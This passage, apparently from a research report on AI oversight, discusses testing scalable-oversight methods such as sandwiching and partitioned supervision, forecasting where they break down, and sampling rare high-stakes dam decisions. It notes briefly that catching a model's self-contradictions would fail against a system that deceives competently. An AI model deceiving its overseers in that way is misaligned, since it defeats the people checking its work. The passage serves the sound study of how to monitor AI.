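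A method can also stop working abruptly, and a smooth curve based on today's systems would not predict this. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, many of the people who caught the model's mistakes did so by getting it to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues expect this method to fail against a system that deceives competently or is consistently wrong.

Researchers could at least test their predictions by fitting a curve to data from the four weaker systems, publishing a forecast for the fifth, and doing the same whenever a stronger system comes out. Each correct forecast would extend the tested range a little.

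Sandwiching is also limited by its need for an answer key, which outside a simulator has to come from experts who know more than the system does. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) partly gets around this by using specialists who cannot give the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has four options and the specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the system chooses the ruled-out option 5 per cent of the time, it must be wrong about 15 per cent of the time. This method estimates the system's overall error rate but doesn't identify all the proposals an overseer should have refused.

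### Rare decisions

A random sample of ordinary work usually includes few of the decisions that matter most. If one storm in 1,000 threatens the dam, a random sample of 1,000 storms has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such storm. The study therefore needs a second random sample, drawn only from extreme storms. Researchers should report its results separately, because a few decisions that nobody could explain would be hard to notice among hundreds of easy ones.

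The acceptable error rate also has to be lower. Approving one bad proposal in 20 may be tolerable when a mistake would only waste some water, but not when the dam could fail. Showing that overseers approve fewer than one bad proposal in 1,000 takes about 3,000 judgements without a wrongful approval, for each pairing at each limit. Researchers could probably collect that many for only a few pairings, and would do best to choose the ones with the widest gaps.

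Even then, the extreme storms would come from a simulator, which contains only the dangers its designers thought of. Participants would also know that no real valley would flood. Reviews of real emergencies and near misses could add some evidence, but there would be few of them, and each would involve whichever system and operator were on duty at the time.
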